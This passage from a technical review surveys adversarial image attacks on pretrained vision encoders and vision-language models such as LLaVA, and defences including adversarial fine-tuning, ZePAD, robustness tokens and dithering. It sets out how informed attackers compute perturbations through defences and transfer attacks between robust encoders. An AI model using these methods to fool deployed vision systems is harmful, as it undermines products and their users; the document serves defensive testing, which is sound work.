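Zheng and colleagues computed the test attacks on the public encoders and do not report recomputing them on the defended models. These results therefore don't show how well the classifiers would withstand an attacker who has their defended weights.

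In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked adversarially trained models directly. Plain PGD fooled four robust ImageNet classifiers on 14% to 42% of images with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and on 63% to 95% with a limit of 16/255. An attacker with the weights of the defended CIFAR-10 classifiers would therefore probably do much better than the table suggests.

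### Adding other encoders

Adversarial fine-tuning can lower clean accuracy even more on harder tasks. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* introduced one such method, Gen-AF, in 2024. According to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but cut clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%.

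The 2026 paper proposes a defence called ZePAD, which tries to avoid this cost by combining three encoders. Two are public encoders that the developer fine-tunes adversarially, and the third is trained only on the developer's own clean images. Each has its own head, and the more confident heads get more weight. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from head $i$, its weight is proportional to

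$$c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

The idea is that the locally trained encoder will be most confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones.

The tests used ResNet18 encoders from 11 pretraining methods and universal patterns limited to 10/255. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet and tested on the photographs in STL10, average accuracy rose from 36.0% to 71.0% under attack and from 63.7% to 80.6% on clean images.

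The gain in clean accuracy probably comes from training on the developer's own images, because the baseline seems to be a head on an unchanged encoder. When the encoder was pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the task was also CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, but accuracy under attack still rose from 22.4% to 78.3%.

Another experiment separated the effect of the extra encoders from that of the adversarial training. For a DINO encoder tested on animal photographs, accuracy under attack was 35.5% without a defence, 59.4% with extra encoders but no adversarial training, and 74.7% with both. Much of the protection therefore came from using encoders that the attack had not targeted. An attacker who guessed which public encoders the product used could attack them together.

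The main tests also don't show how well ZePAD resists perturbations computed for each image. On AugReg and DINO, good results against a universal pattern poorly predicted resistance to per-image ones. A product that uses ZePAD also has to run three encoders for every image.

### Secret tokens

Developers can also leave the encoder frozen and add a few secret tokens to its input. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, trained ten such tokens $r$ for DINOv2 by maximising

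$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos\left(f([r,x]),f(x)\right)+\cos\left(f([r,x']),f(x)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $x'$ is its attacked copy and $f$ gives the encoder's features. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, and the second moves the features of attacked images back towards the clean ones. Training took only 1,600 images.

The tokens lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by an average of half a point and did not reduce segmentation mIoU on average. Under attacks at about 40 dB, the tokens raised the Base model's classification accuracy from 0% to 50.0% and its mIoU from 3.1 to 23.4, about half of the clean mIoU of 45.0. With the tokens, classification accuracy under attack increased with encoder size, from 31.9% for Small to 63.1% for Giant.

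All these attacks were made without considering the tokens. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy acknowledge that an attacker could train similar tokens and use them to make a stronger attack. Since training takes so little compute, they could train many sets of tokens and look for a perturbation that works against all of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a perturbation would also work against the developer's set.

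### Processing the image first

Input processing doesn't change the encoder, so developers can add it to a finished product. In 2024, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* judged this approach impractical for pretrained encoders because it noticeably reduced performance on clean inputs. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) report a better balance between protection and clean performance using Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old technique for printing images with few colours.

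Dithering rounds each colour value in the image to one of a few levels, pixel by pixel, and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels it has not yet reached. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a value of 60 becomes 0, and the missing 60 makes some of its neighbours more likely to round up. A change of three grey levels usually disappears in the rounding, but occasionally it pushes a value to a different level. Either way, the attack loses most of its fine pattern. An optional blur then smooths the result.

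The table gives results for a frozen DINOv2 Small encoder with task heads, under the structure-invariant attack, the strongest of the three tested, with a perturbation limit of 3/255. The diffusion method adds noise to the image, then removes the noise with an image generator. Scores are accuracy for classification, mIoU for segmentation and mean average precision for retrieval.

| Processing | Classification: clean | Attacked | Segmentation: clean | Attacked | Retrieval: clean | Attacked |
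|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.4 | 79.3 | 21.3 | 84.5 | 0.6 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 | 2.8 | 78.6 | 25.6 | 84.6 | 12.8 |
| Diffusion, high noise | 80.6 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 58.2 |
| Blur | 90.8 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 57.5 | 82.1 | 75.0 |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7 | 75.2 | 73.0 | 60.8 | 77.1 | 72.0 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8 | 79.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 77.1 | 71.6 |

Blur alone provides most of the protection. Adding dithering improves classification under attack by 10 points and segmentation by 7, but makes retrieval worse. The number of dithering levels also matters, since dithering to ten levels without blur left classification accuracy at 2.1% under attack.

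Dithering worked better with larger encoders. On the retrieval task, DINOv2 Large with three-level dithering and no blur scored 88.9 under attack, the same as it scored with no attack and no defence.

Three-level dithering raised PaliGemma's accuracy under attack from 71.0% to 88.3% on yes-or-no questions and from 32.4% to 55.9% on questions answered with a number. On clean images, it lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on yes-or-no questions and 10 on number questions, and it lowered the caption score by more than a fifth.

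### Attackers who know about the processing

Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the product dithers its input. This attacker sometimes rounds the image during the attack and computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. With dithering and blur in place, the best version of this attack lowered DINOv2's classification accuracy by only 2.2 points, from 79.6% to 77.3%.

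This is weak evidence of resistance to an informed attacker. The attack as described does not include the blur, although it would be easy to add to the gradient calculation. When the attacker rounded the image at every step, an undefended DINOv2 kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary attack. Extra knowledge should not make an attacker worse off, so a better-designed attack would probably do more damage. Dithering and blur also preserve the average colour of small areas, so an attacker might do better with smooth perturbations.

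Wang, Zheng and colleagues showed how much an informed attack can matter by placing eight cleaning methods in front of a ResNet-50 classifier and attacking it at 4/255. The informed attacker computed gradients through DDIM, a fast diffusion cleaner that was not one of the eight, and averaged them over five random runs. The table shows attack success for three of the eight methods.

| Cleaning method | Attack that ignores cleaning | Attack computed through DDIM |
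|---|---|---|
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure, a diffusion cleaner | 6.0% | 63.6% |

These rates include images that the classifier got wrong after cleaning even without an attack, about 11% with Gaussian blur. When the attacker computed the gradient through the Gaussian cleaner, the attack succeeded every time.

The informed attack succeeded on at least 58% of images with every cleaning method, so switching between these methods at random would probably not help much. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not test dithering or DINOv2, but their results suggest that a product relying on dithering and blur could lose much of its protection once an attacker accounts for both.

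### Robust encoders that share a weakness

A developer who builds a vision-language model can replace its image encoder with an adversarially trained version. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this in LLaVA by comparing ordinary CLIP with three robust encoders, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. They kept the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder the same. They attacked the loss on the correct answer and tested only questions that all the systems had answered correctly on clean images. Each cell gives the attack success rate at 4/255, then at 16/255.

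| Attack computed with | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% / 39.6% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.6% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| FARE | 2.2% / 31.0% | 13.8% / 34.6% | 7.0% / 25.0% | 11.6% / 33.4% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% / 28.2% | 6.4% / 34.6% | 13.8% / 35.8% | 6.2% / 34.8% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% / 29.8% | 11.8% / 32.6% | 6.0% / 23.8% | 12.8% / 33.2% |

Attacks computed with ordinary CLIP almost never worked on the robust encoders, even at 16/255, but attacks computed with one robust encoder often worked on another. A developer who tested only attacks from ordinary CLIP might therefore wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. At 4/255, the attack computed with FARE was almost as successful on SimCLIP as SimCLIP's own attack. At 16/255, the robust encoders were nearly as vulnerable to one another's attacks as ordinary CLIP was to its own.

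To find out why, Wang, Zheng and colleagues recorded whether raising each pixel value slightly would increase the loss, decrease it or have almost no effect. The resulting maps were similar among the robust encoders but had almost nothing in common with CLIP's. The researchers think adversarial training makes models rely on similar parts of an image, which leaves them with similar weaknesses.

The strongest transfer at 4/255 was between FARE and SimCLIP, which both use adversarial training without labels. This fits the explanation, though it is only one pair. Sharing a language model with the target also helps the attacker, who may not have the same one in practice. But it can't fully explain this result, because the systems with ordinary CLIP encoders and those with robust encoders shared it too, and transfer between them was weaker.

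Robust models can also help an attacker fool ordinary ones. With perturbations of up to 16/255, plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled three ordinary classifiers of other designs on 68% to 79% of images. The same attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other classifiers on only 6% of images on average. Robust encoders are still a reasonable choice because they are much harder to fool with small perturbations, but a developer who adopts one should test it with attacks computed on other public robust encoders.

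### Checks before deployment

Some of the following advice comes directly from experiments, and some is inferred from them.

| Question for the team | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is the encoder public? | If so, assume that the attacker has it, and do not rely on a secret head. | Tested on several frozen encoders |
| Is the defence public? | Compute attacks through it, or through a similar public defence. | Tested for robust encoders and image cleaning; inferred for secret tokens |
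| Which layers does the head read? | Attack those layers separately, then all layers together. | Inferred, because no published scan varied the layers the head reads |
| How much of the encoder did the team retrain? | Expect little protection from LoRA, and measure the effect of full fine-tuning. | LoRA tested in two studies; results for full fine-tuning conflict |
| Which layers are vulnerable in the finished product? | Run a layer scan and state the budget. | Inferred from scans in research |

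Keeping the head secret gives little protection because an attacker can train a substitute, as Musso and colleagues did. Ordinary quality tests are not enough either. Pulfer and colleagues distinguish robustness to common changes, such as compression and blur, from security against deliberate attacks. DINOv2 classification and segmentation systems performed well under the common changes but failed under attack.

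A team should run the layer scan at both 40 dB and 10/255, the budgets used in the conflicting studies of full fine-tuning. The scan should include every processing step in the finished product, and the attacker should account for those steps when computing the perturbation. The team should repeat the scan whenever it changes the encoder, the head or the image processing, since each can change which layer is most vulnerable.

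The team should also measure how much any defence lowers accuracy on the team's own clean images, since the drop varied widely between encoders and tasks. For example, a product that counts objects may lose more accuracy from dithering than one that answers yes-or-no questions.
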